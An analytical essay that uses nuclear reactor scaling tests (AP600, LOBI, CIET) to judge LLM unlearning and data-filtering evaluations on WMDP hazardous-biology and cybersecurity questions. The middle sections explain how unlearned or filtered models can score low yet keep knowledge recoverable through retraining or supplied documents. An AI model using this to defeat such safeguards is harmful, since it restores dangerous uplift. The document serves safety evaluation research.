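Engineers can learn more from comparing two facilities when a known distortion is much stronger in one than in the other. LOBI, SPES, BETHSY and LSTF all kept the plant's full height, with about 1/712, 1/427, 1/100 and 1/48 of its volume. By the formula for a simple pipe, LOBI has about 27 times the plant's wall area per litre and LSTF about seven times. If hot walls strongly affected the outcome of an accident, results from these two facilities should differ. Similar results would suggest that hot walls matter little in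 that accident, and they should matter even less in the plant.

The same comparison cannot reveal an error that all four share. All four used electric heaters and were too narrow to reproduce some of the sideways flow in a large vessel. The comparison also cannot reveal a flow pattern that first appears at full size.

Disagreement between tests is also hard to interpret, because facilities differ in more than scale. Semiscale and LOFT, for example, also differed in downcomer shape. Engineers can often resolve this by simulating both tests with the same code. If the code reproduces both results using each facility's actual shape, the disagreement becomes evidence for the code.

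### How the AP600 won approval

In 1992, Westinghouse applied for US approval of the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor with passive emergency cooling. Bhowmik and colleagues describe the phases of an accident caused by a small break in this family of reactors. The pressure falls as water escapes, and coolant circulates without pumps. Valves then open in stages to lower the pressure further, until water from a large tank inside the containment building can flow into the reactor by gravity. Long-term cooling follows. The last phases depend on small differences in pressure, so friction and water level matter much more than in a reactor with powerful pumps.

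Westinghouse originally planned to test the whole AP600 system at an Oregon State University facility, later called APEX. The facility was a quarter of the plant's height and could not reach the plant's operating pressure. In 1992 NRC staff objected that a low-pressure facility could not show how the passive systems would interact early in an accident, and asked for integral tests at full height and full pressure. Westinghouse agreed and adapted the SPES facility, which became SPES-2. The NRC then paid for its own tests in LSTF, which Japanese engineers modified to resemble the AP600.

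The last row of the table is a calculation for a simple pipe and gives only a rough idea of the distortion from hot walls and heat losses.

| | SPES-2 | LSTF | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Full | Full | 1/4 |
| Volume | 1/395 | About 1/30 | 1/192 |
| Pressure | Full | Full | Reduced |
| Wall area per litre, compared with the plant | 20 times | 5.5 times | 7 times |

Each facility had a distortion that another could help offset. Westinghouse used SPES-2 mainly for the early, high-pressure part of an accident. SPES-2 was so slender that it lost too much heat to the room. Its operators added heating power to compensate, which corrected the total energy but could not put the heat back exactly where the facility had lost it. APEX was wider for its height and better suited to the slow later phases, when the plant's pressure would be low. LSTF was the largest, but it was modeled on an older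 plant, so it had two cold legs instead of the AP600's four.

The NRC's contractors carried out separate scaling analyses of all three facilities, and its staff compared the tests with Westinghouse's calculations and their own. The NRC therefore did not have to accept any of the facilities as a faithful copy of the whole accident. This evidence was stronger than results from one facility would have been, especially because the NRC had chosen and paid for some of the tests itself. The agency certified the design in December 1999, more than seven years after the application.

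The NRC reviewed the same evidence again when Westinghouse proposed the AP1000, a similar reactor with about 75% more thermal power. More power produces more steam, and faster steam carries more water out through the valves, a process called entrainment. NRC staff accepted most of the AP600 tests for the new design but questioned whether they covered entrainment during the last stage of depressurisation. No one had found a fault in the original experiments, but entrainment might matter more at the higher power. Westinghouse responded partly with calculations based on pessimistic assumptions about the lost water. Oregon State raised the heating power of APEX and enlarged its relief lines, and the NRC used the modified facility for confirmatory tests.

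### A procedure that rests on an uncertain test

In one LOBI experiment, cold water took minutes to reach the bottom of an empty steam generator. The case had no such resolution, although some plants' emergency procedures already relied on this kind of injection. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts it among the achievements of scaling research. This is partly fair, because the test exposed a serious error in the code, but it did not establish how long the water would take to reach the bottom in a plant.

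Section 50.43(e) applies to new designs, so a requirement like it would not have caught this problem in plants that were already running. Engineers usually develop emergency procedures from realistic calculations, with only a limited number of extra runs to cover uncertainty. They have used UMAE for one such procedure, to estimate how long operators have to act after a 4-inch break in a cold leg. UMAE would not help with the LOBI result, because data from one facility cannot show whether the code's error depends on scale.

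As a rough calculation, suppose the delay at LOBI was three minutes and the passage behaved like a simple pipe, with 27 times the plant's wall area per litre. If the delay is proportional to that area, it would be about seven seconds in the plant. If it depends mainly on the height of the hot wall, it could still be close to three minutes, because LOBI had the plant's full height. Operators could ignore a seven-second delay, but a three-minute delay might determine whether the fuel overheats.

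Under Regulatory Guide 1.203, an engineer in this position would go back to step 7 and look for better data. A separate-effect test could answer much of the question without a complete reactor circuit. It would use a tall section of steam generator with a passage of the right width and walls at the right temperature. Until someone runs that test, a cautious operator could assume the full delay measured at LOBI and check whether the procedure still cools the core in time. If it does, the operator does not need to know the true delay. Otherwise, the operator should prepare another way to cool the core before relying on the injection.

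## What a low score on a hazard question set leaves open

Under Regulatory Guide 1.203, engineers have to work out how a test facility's distortions affect its results before relying on them. A low score on WMDP needs the same scrutiny, because a language model can score lower and still be just as able to help an attacker.

### Answering without seeing the question

A student who has not studied can sometimes pass a multiple-choice test by picking the longest answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that this trick gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They also gave three language models only the four choices, without the question, and the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. The best one, Llama 3.3 70B, had probably not memorized the answers, because its developers report that its knowledge ends in December 2023,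 before WMDP came out.

All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly in this way. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a stricter test.

The question set also has a fill-in version. The model is given only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The most probable one counts as its answer. Because the model does not see the choices together, it cannot compare them and pick the odd one out. This version has 1,076 questions. The other 197 were left out because they make no sense without the choices (some have "all of the above" as an option). The model does not write its own answer, and there are still four to choose from, so chance is still 25%.

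O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to see how a model that really lacks the knowledge scores on these tests. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they used a strong filter that removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist words and phrases. This removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The weak filter was the same except in the last phase of training, when a second program classified about half of the flagged documents as harmless and let them through. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

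| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 stricter questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 fill-in questions | 36.3 | About chance | About chance |

The filtered models knew very little of this biology and still scored about 40% on the full set. Unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31.2%, well below what it could have scored by always picking the longest answer. A model that had only lost the knowledge should still be able to use such tricks, so RMU probably also damaged its ability to handle questions on the subject. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it casts doubt on the usual way of reading these scores. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, treats lower WMDP accuracy as more successful forgetting and gives 25%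 as the chance level. Once a score is below about 40%, a further fall may only mean that the model has become worse at taking the test.

The name "shortcut questions" is a little misleading, because these questions also measure knowledge. After the earlier correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 64% on the shortcut questions and the strongly filtered one 32%. On the stricter questions, they scored 24% and 13%. Filtering roughly halved the score on both sets, which would be strange if the shortcut questions tested only exam technique. Some knowledge of biology is probably enough to pick the one true statement out of four without seeing the question. An evaluator who drops all 405 shortcut questions therefore loses some evidence of what the model learned.

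The chance-level results on the fill-in version are less impressive than they seem, because the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, not far above chance. Stronger models also score much lower on this version than on the full set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 72.4% to 46.3%. It may have relied on shortcuts in the full set, but it may also have learned some of the facts in different wording. The format can change how two models compare. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by eight points on the full set but tied with it on the fill-in version.

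O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false. They hoped to reduce the models' knowledge of biology further, but scores often went up. The models should not have learned correct facts from false statements, so the team suspects that text in the style of biology made them better at exploiting cues in the test.

The filtered models might also have scored low because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the stricter questions, but the gap between them remained at about ten points, so lack of practice does not explain the difference.

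### Questions that the removed text does not answer

When a developer makes a model unlearn a set of documents, a fall in its score shows that it has forgotten what the documents said only if they contained the answers. *SHRED* searched for longer words from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

The researchers then read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and found that four of the matches were accidental. One question was about an address in a computer's memory, but the document used "address" for the number that identifies a network card. Another required the model to work out the output of a short program, which depends more on reasoning than recall. From this sample, they estimate that a model could learn the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the documents.

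The estimate is very uncertain because a result of one in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. One-fifth of 46.1% is 9%, slightly below the reported range. The search also misses short words, abbreviations and passages that express the answer in other terms. But nobody reports having read the biology matches, and a common word such as "protein" would appear in thousands of biology papers. The 92.9% figure could therefore be much too high as a measure of what can be learned from the documents.

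Still, the estimate helps interpret a fall in the score. If the documents cover 15% of the cybersecurity questions, a model that knew all of those answers and has to guess after unlearning would lose 0.15 × 75, or about 11 percentage points. Zephyr-7B had probably known only about a quarter of the answers, so forgetting the documents should have lowered its score by only about three points. RMU lowered it by almost 16. The unlearning method introduced in *SHRED*, which targets the documents' specific content, lowered the score by three to five. If the estimate is roughly right, most of RMU's effect came from disrupting the model's handling of computer security in general.

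General disruption could make a model safer, since one that cannot reason about computer security would be of little use to a hacker. But a lower score on four-choice questions does not show that the disruption extends to writing programs and finding flaws in them, so the developer would have to show that separately.

Filtering also depends on the choice of documents. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the 24,453 biology papers that the WMDP team supplies for unlearning, so the filter and the test share some sources. A filtered model could do badly on WMDP and still have learned hazardous biology from a very different kind of text. To reduce this risk, O'Brien's team trained the second program in the filter on versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their tests, but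 on a sample that included ordinary web pages, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. This is a good trade for a safety claim, because an overly broad filter is less likely to miss dangerous text.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Li and colleagues tried a probe and an automated search on models unlearned with RMU and recovered almost nothing. Later studies, including *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026), recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning methods had apparently removed. The early results may well have been correct, but they showed only that two particular attempts had failed.

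Retraining can also bring an unlearned model's score back up. To check whether the model is only learning the material afresh, researchers can give the same retraining to a model that never saw the material. *SHRED* includes this comparison, using harmless questions about invented authors. After a little retraining, the average probability that the model without prior exposure gave to correct answers rose by 0.05. For a model that had unlearned the material with RMU, it rose by 0.67 from near zero. Most of that gain must have come from knowledge the model still had.

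For biology, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. Before any retraining, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the stricter multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so on the fill-in version. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have preferred circuit breaking. But its protection wore off quickly under retraining, whereas the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The team estimates that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards.

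They concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think finding enough good text would be harder, since the WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. This seems plausible for an individual but much less so for a government.

Filtering has a different weakness, which an ordinary WMDP score would not reveal. The team wrote 1,000 new biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers and tested the models on each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summary, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

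A low score on questions asked without documents therefore does not show that a model cannot explain or apply a document supplied by an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could read the document without the model's help, which would limit the uplift. This objection is strong if the attacker is a trained biologist, but a novice might find the paper easily and not understand it, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

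### Tuning to a public test

Once researchers develop methods to lower the score on a public test, the score no longer independently measures those methods. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024. In 82% of them, researchers judged success with one set of questions the model should no longer answer and another it should still answer. Two benchmarks, WMDP and TOFU (a set of questions about invented authors), accounted for 31% of the papers. Several papers relied on WMDP alone, despite its creators' warning.

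Without a separate set of development questions, researchers have to look at the test questions while designing their methods. Sometimes the test is also the only definition of what the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues found that apparent successes often disappeared after small, harmless changes to the questions. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) raises a similar concern about TOFU, which reuses its training questions in the evaluation.

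Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 30% on biology questions of this kind. On 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the lowest of 20 independent scores would be about 27.6% on average. The effect is probably smaller in practice because all the versions answer the same questions, and a larger test would reduce it.

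A larger test of the same kind would not prevent a method from exploiting the format. Imagine two methods applied to Zephyr-7B, which could answer about 52% of the biology questions without guessing before unlearning. One erases half of that knowledge, and the model scores about 45%. The other erases nothing but makes the model choose at random whenever a biology question comes with four options, and the model scores 25%. Researchers who select for low scores will prefer the second method, even though an attacker could still get all the original knowledge by asking in another way.

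The questions about knowledge to be kept are supposed to detect crude methods, but they can also mislead. They include virology questions from MMLU, and virology overlaps heavily with the hazardous biology, which is why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their measure of harmless biology. A method that removes nearly all the WMDP biology and keeps virology intact may be very precise, or it may have learned to recognize the style of WMDP questions.

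*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a newer method that, on two small models, scores lower than RMU on WMDP biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher on MMLU. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this is a real improvement or a closer fit to the test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is more cautious, treating a reduced WMDP score as a proxy that does not demonstrate complete or robust removal.

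In CSAU, engineers freeze the code before they assess it. Unlearning researchers could likewise finish a method before scoring it, then score it once on questions that nobody had used to develop it. O'Brien and colleagues took the smaller precaution of doing little tuning of their filter's second stage, to avoid overfitting it to the available data.

### How closely scores follow general ability

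Most language models have had no unlearning, and their WMDP scores depend largely on how capable they are overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for chat models. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same mean and spread. Their measure of general ability was the first principal component of these scores, which is the weighted combination on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

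They compared this measure with WMDP using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their published figures are negative because they counted lower WMDP accuracy as safer. The table reverses the sign to show how WMDP accuracy relates to general ability and to the computation used in training.

| WMDP subject | General ability | Training computation |
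|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high compared with the average of 0.675 between pairs of the general tests, although the comparison is slightly unfair because a combined score averages out the quirks of individual tests. For ordinary models, WMDP seems to behave much like another test of general knowledge.

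Ren and colleagues define "safetywashing" as passing off general improvement as progress in safety. They conclude that WMDP is not prone to this, because a more capable model gets a worse safety score. They are right, but a model can also get a good safety score just by being weak. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found the lowest WMDP scores in two models built for science, Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE, and took them to suggest reduced potential for misuse. This may be true, but if the two models are weak in general, an ordinary knowledge test would have supported the same conclusion.

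The correlation also gives no reason to trust a low score after unlearning. After RMU, Yi-34B scored close to chance on WMDP biology but still above 70% on MMLU. An ordinary model with that MMLU score would be very unlikely to score so low on WMDP biology. Unlearning breaks the usual relation between the two scores, so experience with ordinary models is a poor guide to what an unlearned model can do. Emergency cooling engineers had a similar problem when formulas fitted to small vessels failed at full size because water and steam met differently.

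This matters more now that ordinary models score so high. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for CWM, a programming model, and three similarly capable open models. CWM scored 78.1% in biology, compared with 83% to 86% for the others, and 64.6% in chemistry, compared with 66% to 77%. The four models ranked in the same order in both subjects, which would be expected if general ability drove the scores, though four models are too few to show much. One of them refused to answer 1.7% of the chemistry questions, so refusals had little effect on these results.

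According to the report, CWM performs on par with or below its peers. This supports an argument that releasing it adds little danger, but not an argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Capable open models score around 80% in biology, so a capable model that scores near 25% has very probably been through unlearning or filtering.

### When several tests agree

A low score is much better evidence when different kinds of test agree. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that no single benchmark is inherently better than the others and calls for more diverse ones. But the tests must be able to fail for different reasons. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring misleadingly low on a multiple-choice test and the same chance on a fill-in test. If the causes are unrelated, both scores will be misleadingly low only 4% of the time. If whatever lowers one score also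 lowers the other, the chance is still 20%.

Low scores in several formats are stronger evidence of missing knowledge in a filtered model than in an unlearned one. The disruption that RMU causes could lower an unlearned model's scores in every format at once, whereas filtering leaves the model's processing intact. Comparing formats can also help explain a rise in the score. One type of attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in scores, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than uncovering knowledge.

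The results from the stricter questions, the fill-in version, the extra practice and the retraining are good evidence that the filtered models have little of the biology knowledge in WMDP. But these models are fairly weak, since the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set. Filtering may not work as well on a much larger model, which might infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

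The tests also use the same questions as WMDP, and the filter uses the same papers. A developer could address this by having different experts write new questions from sources that weren't used for the filter. Some of the questions should require a written answer rather than a choice from a list. The questions would have to stay private, or researchers would start tuning their methods to them.

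## Harmless stand-in subjects and substitute fluids

Small language models contain too little knowledge about weapons for researchers to measure how well a method removes it, and large models are expensive to train from scratch. Researchers comparing removal methods therefore often use a surrogate topic, which is a harmless subject that a small model can learn, such as medicine. They assume that a method that removes knowledge of the surrogate topic would also remove knowledge of the dangerous subject.

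### Filtering out medicine word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to stop them from learning medicine. *Deep Ignorance* had filtered whole documents, but Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, because an article about farming may contain one sentence on vaccines. Only 23% of the pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, and about half of the text on those pages was not medical.

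The researchers labeled the tokens using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text, then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. They tried two token filters, loss masking and removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces these tokens with a blank marker.

They measured the effect by comparing filtered models with ordinary ones. If a filtered model trained with computation C₁ predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a smaller amount C₂, the slowdown is C₁/C₂. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

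The figure of 7,000 is probably less certain than it looks. Under the training rule they followed, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model used about 900 times as much computation as their smallest. An ordinary model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would be smaller than their smallest, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend line.

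The other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in subjects further from medicine. They also answered common health questions correctly far less often, as judged by another language model. The drop was about 10-fold according to one of the paper's figures and up to 20-fold according to another. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one filtered model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C.

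When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model also lost some harmless knowledge.

### Confining biology to part of the model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method designed to tolerate labelling errors. It trains the model on the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training.

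They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training on an article labelled as biology could change only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched these parts off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles in the normal way.

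The table compares the method with two document filters. Each figure is the percentage of its training computation that an ordinary model could skip and still predict that kind of text equally well. The figure should be high for biology and low for all other text.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
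| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The general figures for the filters are negative because the computation saved by filtering went to training on more general text. The differences in biology are larger than they look, since 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and 99% to a 100-fold slowdown. The new method removed the most biology. It damaged related subjects less than the broad filter did, but much more than the narrow one.

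Shilov and colleagues tested labelling errors more directly by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. The model learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the amount. This happened because the unlabelled text mostly changed the parts of the model already set aside for Spanish. The leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

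### What the researchers claim about dangerous subjects

Rathi and Radford call medicine a "representative proxy" and conclude that token filtering would help keep the most advanced models from acquiring unwanted abilities. They say they used medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to use a stand-in, but it does not show that medicine represents a dangerous subject.

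Rathi and Radford do discuss how the result might fail to carry over. Filtering worked better as their models grew, but they suggest that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. The emergency cooling tests give reason to take this seriously, because a trend across small vessels changed at full size. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, and that some of the text that gives a model an ability may not be recognizably about the relevant subject.

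Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments only as a proof of concept. They say that 3.7% is probably more than a dangerous subject's share of real training data, and that their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. They measured only how well the models predicted text, which they acknowledge may not reflect performance on tasks. They repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military topics and found a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to biology, but both experiments used the same model, data and measure.

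All three teams retrained models on the removed subject to see how much text would bring the knowledge back, and all three found that document filtering was harder to undo than a method applied after training. For medicine, document filtering required about 1.5 times as much text as RMU at the largest model size. For Wikipedia biology, the narrow filter required about 6.5 times as much (85 million tokens against 13 million). O'Brien and colleagues estimated more than ten times as much for the hazardous biology behind WMDP, but they compared filtering with other safeguards. The models and procedures also differed, so the subject may not explain the spread in these ratios. I expect filtering to be harder to undo for another dangerous subject too, but I would not use a ratio from medicine to predict how much text an attacker would need.

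Some experiments use subjects closer to the dangerous ones. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the approach that Shilov and colleagues refined, describes a 700-million-parameter model with a removable part. Twenty tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", determined what went into that part. Deleting it made the model much worse at predicting the WMDP team's biology papers than at predicting ordinary web text, even after retraining on two of the papers.

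*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses four specialized subjects with both harmless and harmful applications, in models of up to 800 million parameters. The general training data include ordinary scientific papers, because a model might otherwise predict specialized papers better just by learning how such papers are formatted. This precaution is useful because a model's ability to predict text is already an indirect measure of its ability to help an attacker. But choosing a more relevant subject does not make that measure more direct.

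### Oil in place of molten salt

Nuclear engineers also replace a difficult material with a convenient one. In a fluoride-salt-cooled high-temperature reactor, molten salt carries heat away from the core at roughly 600 to 700 °C. If the pumps stop, the salt should keep circulating because hot salt is lighter than cold. The Compact Integral Effects Test (CIET) at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces this circulation with Dowtherm A, a heat-transfer oil, at 50 to 120 °C.

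*FHR and MSR Thermal Hydraulics Research* (Peterson, 2016) describes two connected loops, one for the reactor's main coolant and one for its backup cooling system. Operators can adjust the friction in each branch with a needle valve. The facility's scaling follows the Mk1 reactor design.

A substitute fluid can let a small copy match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers of the plant. At half size, the Froude number matches if the fluid moves at √(1/2), or about 0.71, times its speed in the plant. The Reynolds number is uL/ν, where ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. With the same salt, it would fall to 0.35 times the plant's value. Both numbers match if the substitute fluid's ν is 0.35 times that of the salt.

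The same choice helps with the Grashof number, which compares buoyancy with viscosity:

Gr = gβΔT·L³ / ν²

Halving the length reduces L³ to an eighth, and the oil's lower kinematic viscosity reduces ν² by the same factor. The Grashof number therefore matches if βΔT, the fraction by which heating expands the fluid, is the same for the oil and the salt. Oil expands more per degree, so it needs a smaller temperature difference.

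There is one more condition, and the engineer cannot meet it by changing the size or speed of the facility. The Prandtl number compares how quickly momentum and heat spread through a fluid:

Pr = μc / k

Here μ is the viscosity, c is the heat capacity per kilogram and k is the thermal conductivity. All three are properties of the fluid, so the engineer has to find a fluid and a temperature that give the right number. Peterson and his co-authors (2016) report in *Nuclear Technology* that Dowtherm A can match the Prandtl, Reynolds and Grashof numbers of the main reactor salts at the same time, at half scale and with less than 2% of the heating power. The documentation for a computer model of the facility, OpenModelica's *TRANSFORM.Examples.CIET Facility.Examples.CIET nureth*, adds the Froude number to the list.

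The quality of the match varies with temperature because viscosity changes a lot as temperature changes, while heat capacity and conductivity change only a little. Energy from Thorium's *Touring UC-Berkeley’s CIET Facility* (2015), a blog post about the method, warns that the salt's Prandtl numbers may not correspond to the oil's over the whole range of a test. An engineer can calculate the distortion at each temperature and decide whether it matters.

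These four groups do not cover every difference between oil and salt. A surface at 650 °C gives off about 47 times as much radiant heat as the same surface at 80 °C, so engineers can learn little from an oil test about radiation inside a salt reactor. Salt can also freeze and block a pipe at temperatures far above those of the oil test, and it can corrode metal in ways that oil does not. Engineers have to study these effects separately.

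Engineers use the oil results to check computer models, as they do with other scaled tests. Dane de Wet and colleagues did this with a model of CIET in *A Frequency Response Approach to Model Validation* (2019). To apply such a model to the reactor, engineers also have to replace the oil's properties with the salt's.

### What the regulator reviewed for Kairos Power

Kairos Power, a company that grew out of the Berkeley research, is developing a commercial reactor of this type. It chose H2TS for its system tests and planned to use heat-transfer oil in place of the reactor's salt, a mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride. In March 2019 it asked the NRC to review its scaling method. The NRC's *Acceptance of “Scaling Methodology for the Kairos Power Testing Program Topical Report”* (2019), issued that June, established only that Kairos's report contained enough information for a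 detailed review.

An independent advisory committee discussed the report in February 2020. According to the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Kairos Power Licensing Subcommittee Open Session* (2020), the agency's staff had settled their questions in meetings with Kairos without needing to send formal requests for more information. The committee discussed the proprietary details in a closed session, so the reviewers could examine material that outside engineers could not. Government experts would probably have to review a test based on secret weapons knowledge in the same way.

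Committee member Jose March-Leuba complained that applicants explain which rules do not apply to them because their reactor is safer, but tend to forget the special characteristics that make it less safe. A researcher who justifies a surrogate topic by listing what it has in common with the dangerous one can likewise overlook how the two differ.

In July 2020 the agency released documents on its safety evaluation of the method, titled *Safety Evaluation For Topical Report KP-TR-006-P, Revision 1* (2020). The agency evaluated a way to calculate the ratios for future tests. Kairos had told the committee in February that its design was still conceptual and would change a lot. Approving the scaling method therefore could not settle how large the distortions would be in the finished facilities, or whether their results would apply to the final reactor.

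### Properties that a surrogate topic would have to match

Engineers chose oil at 80 °C as a stand-in for molten salt because they knew which ratios govern the flow and could calculate them for both fluids. Medicine resembles hazardous biology more closely than the oil resembles the salt, but nobody has shown which properties of a subject determine how well a removal method works. The table lists some likely properties and what the two main studies measured.

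| Property | Medicine | Wikipedia biology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 18% of documents flagged | 3.7% of tokens |
| Overlap with knowledge to be kept | Damage to biology | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
| How easily a classifier recognizes the subject | Classifier accuracy and the effect of added errors | Effect of missing labels, tested with Spanish |
| How far missing facts can be inferred from others | Not measured | Not measured |
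| Depth of skill tested | Exam questions and short answers on health | Text prediction only |

The studies that give a figure give it only for the surrogate subject. A researcher would also need the same figure for the dangerous subject to calculate a distortion.

If the stand-in subject makes up a different share of the data than the real one, removal could look too easy or too hard. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the text on a subject and wrongly flags 1% of everything else in a collection of a trillion tokens. If the subject makes up 10% of the collection, 2 billion unwanted tokens get through, and about 8% of what the filter removes is harmless. If the subject makes up 0.01%, only 2 million unwanted tokens get through, but about 99% of what the filter removes is harmless. A rare subject leaves the model less to learn from, but the developer discards far more harmless text for each unwanted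 passage caught.

Medicine probably differs most from a dangerous subject in how much it overlaps with the knowledge a developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford tried to remove nearly all clinical knowledge, including virology and immunology, and keep the rest of biology. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to keep most virology and immunology for doctors and vaccine researchers, and so would have to separate what to remove from what to keep within those fields. Some evidence suggests this would be harder. Models trained with token filtering could still distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as ordinary models, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore struggle to make such a model refuse questions on one medical field and answer those on another.

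The dangerous subject may also be harder for a classifier to recognize than medicine. Rathi and Radford could use labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and medical text has a distinctive vocabulary. Someone filtering data for the most advanced model may have no stronger model to label that data, and experts may disagree about which passages are dangerous.

Neither study measured how well a model can work out missing facts from the remaining text. The Spanish experiment may be especially misleading, since a model cannot deduce most Spanish words from English stories. A chemist, by contrast, can often work out an unfamiliar step from general principles, and a capable language model might do the same. Retraining shows how quickly a model learns from new text, not what it can infer without it. A more direct test would give models of different sizes questions whose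 answers follow from the text that the filter kept.

The studies also tested skills that were shallow compared with the target capability. A model that cannot explain a common cold would be a poor guide to treating one, so the medical failures are good evidence about basic skills. A person attempting a long laboratory procedure needs different help, such as working out why a step failed and what to try next. A large model might provide this by combining general scientific knowledge with what the person tells it, even if it would fail an exam on the subject the developer removed.

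## What tests closer to the real task have found

Several tests come closer than WMDP to the practical work of a dangerous project. Some consist of practical questions that working scientists find hard, and others compare how well novices do with and without a language model, at a computer or in a laboratory. Language models have looked less helpful in the laboratory than on the question-based tests, but the main laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

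### Questions that require practical experience

LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test about the work of biology researchers. *LABBench2* (2026) introduced a successor that requires written answers and more realistic work, such as finding a document or using information from a file. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the language model. The original format probably made the models look more useful than they were, although the new questions may also be harder.

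The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include images. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the VCT is also a proxy.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's format. Each question offers 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024, depending on the number of statements, compared with 1 in 4 on WMDP. Experts averaged about 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and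 colleagues.

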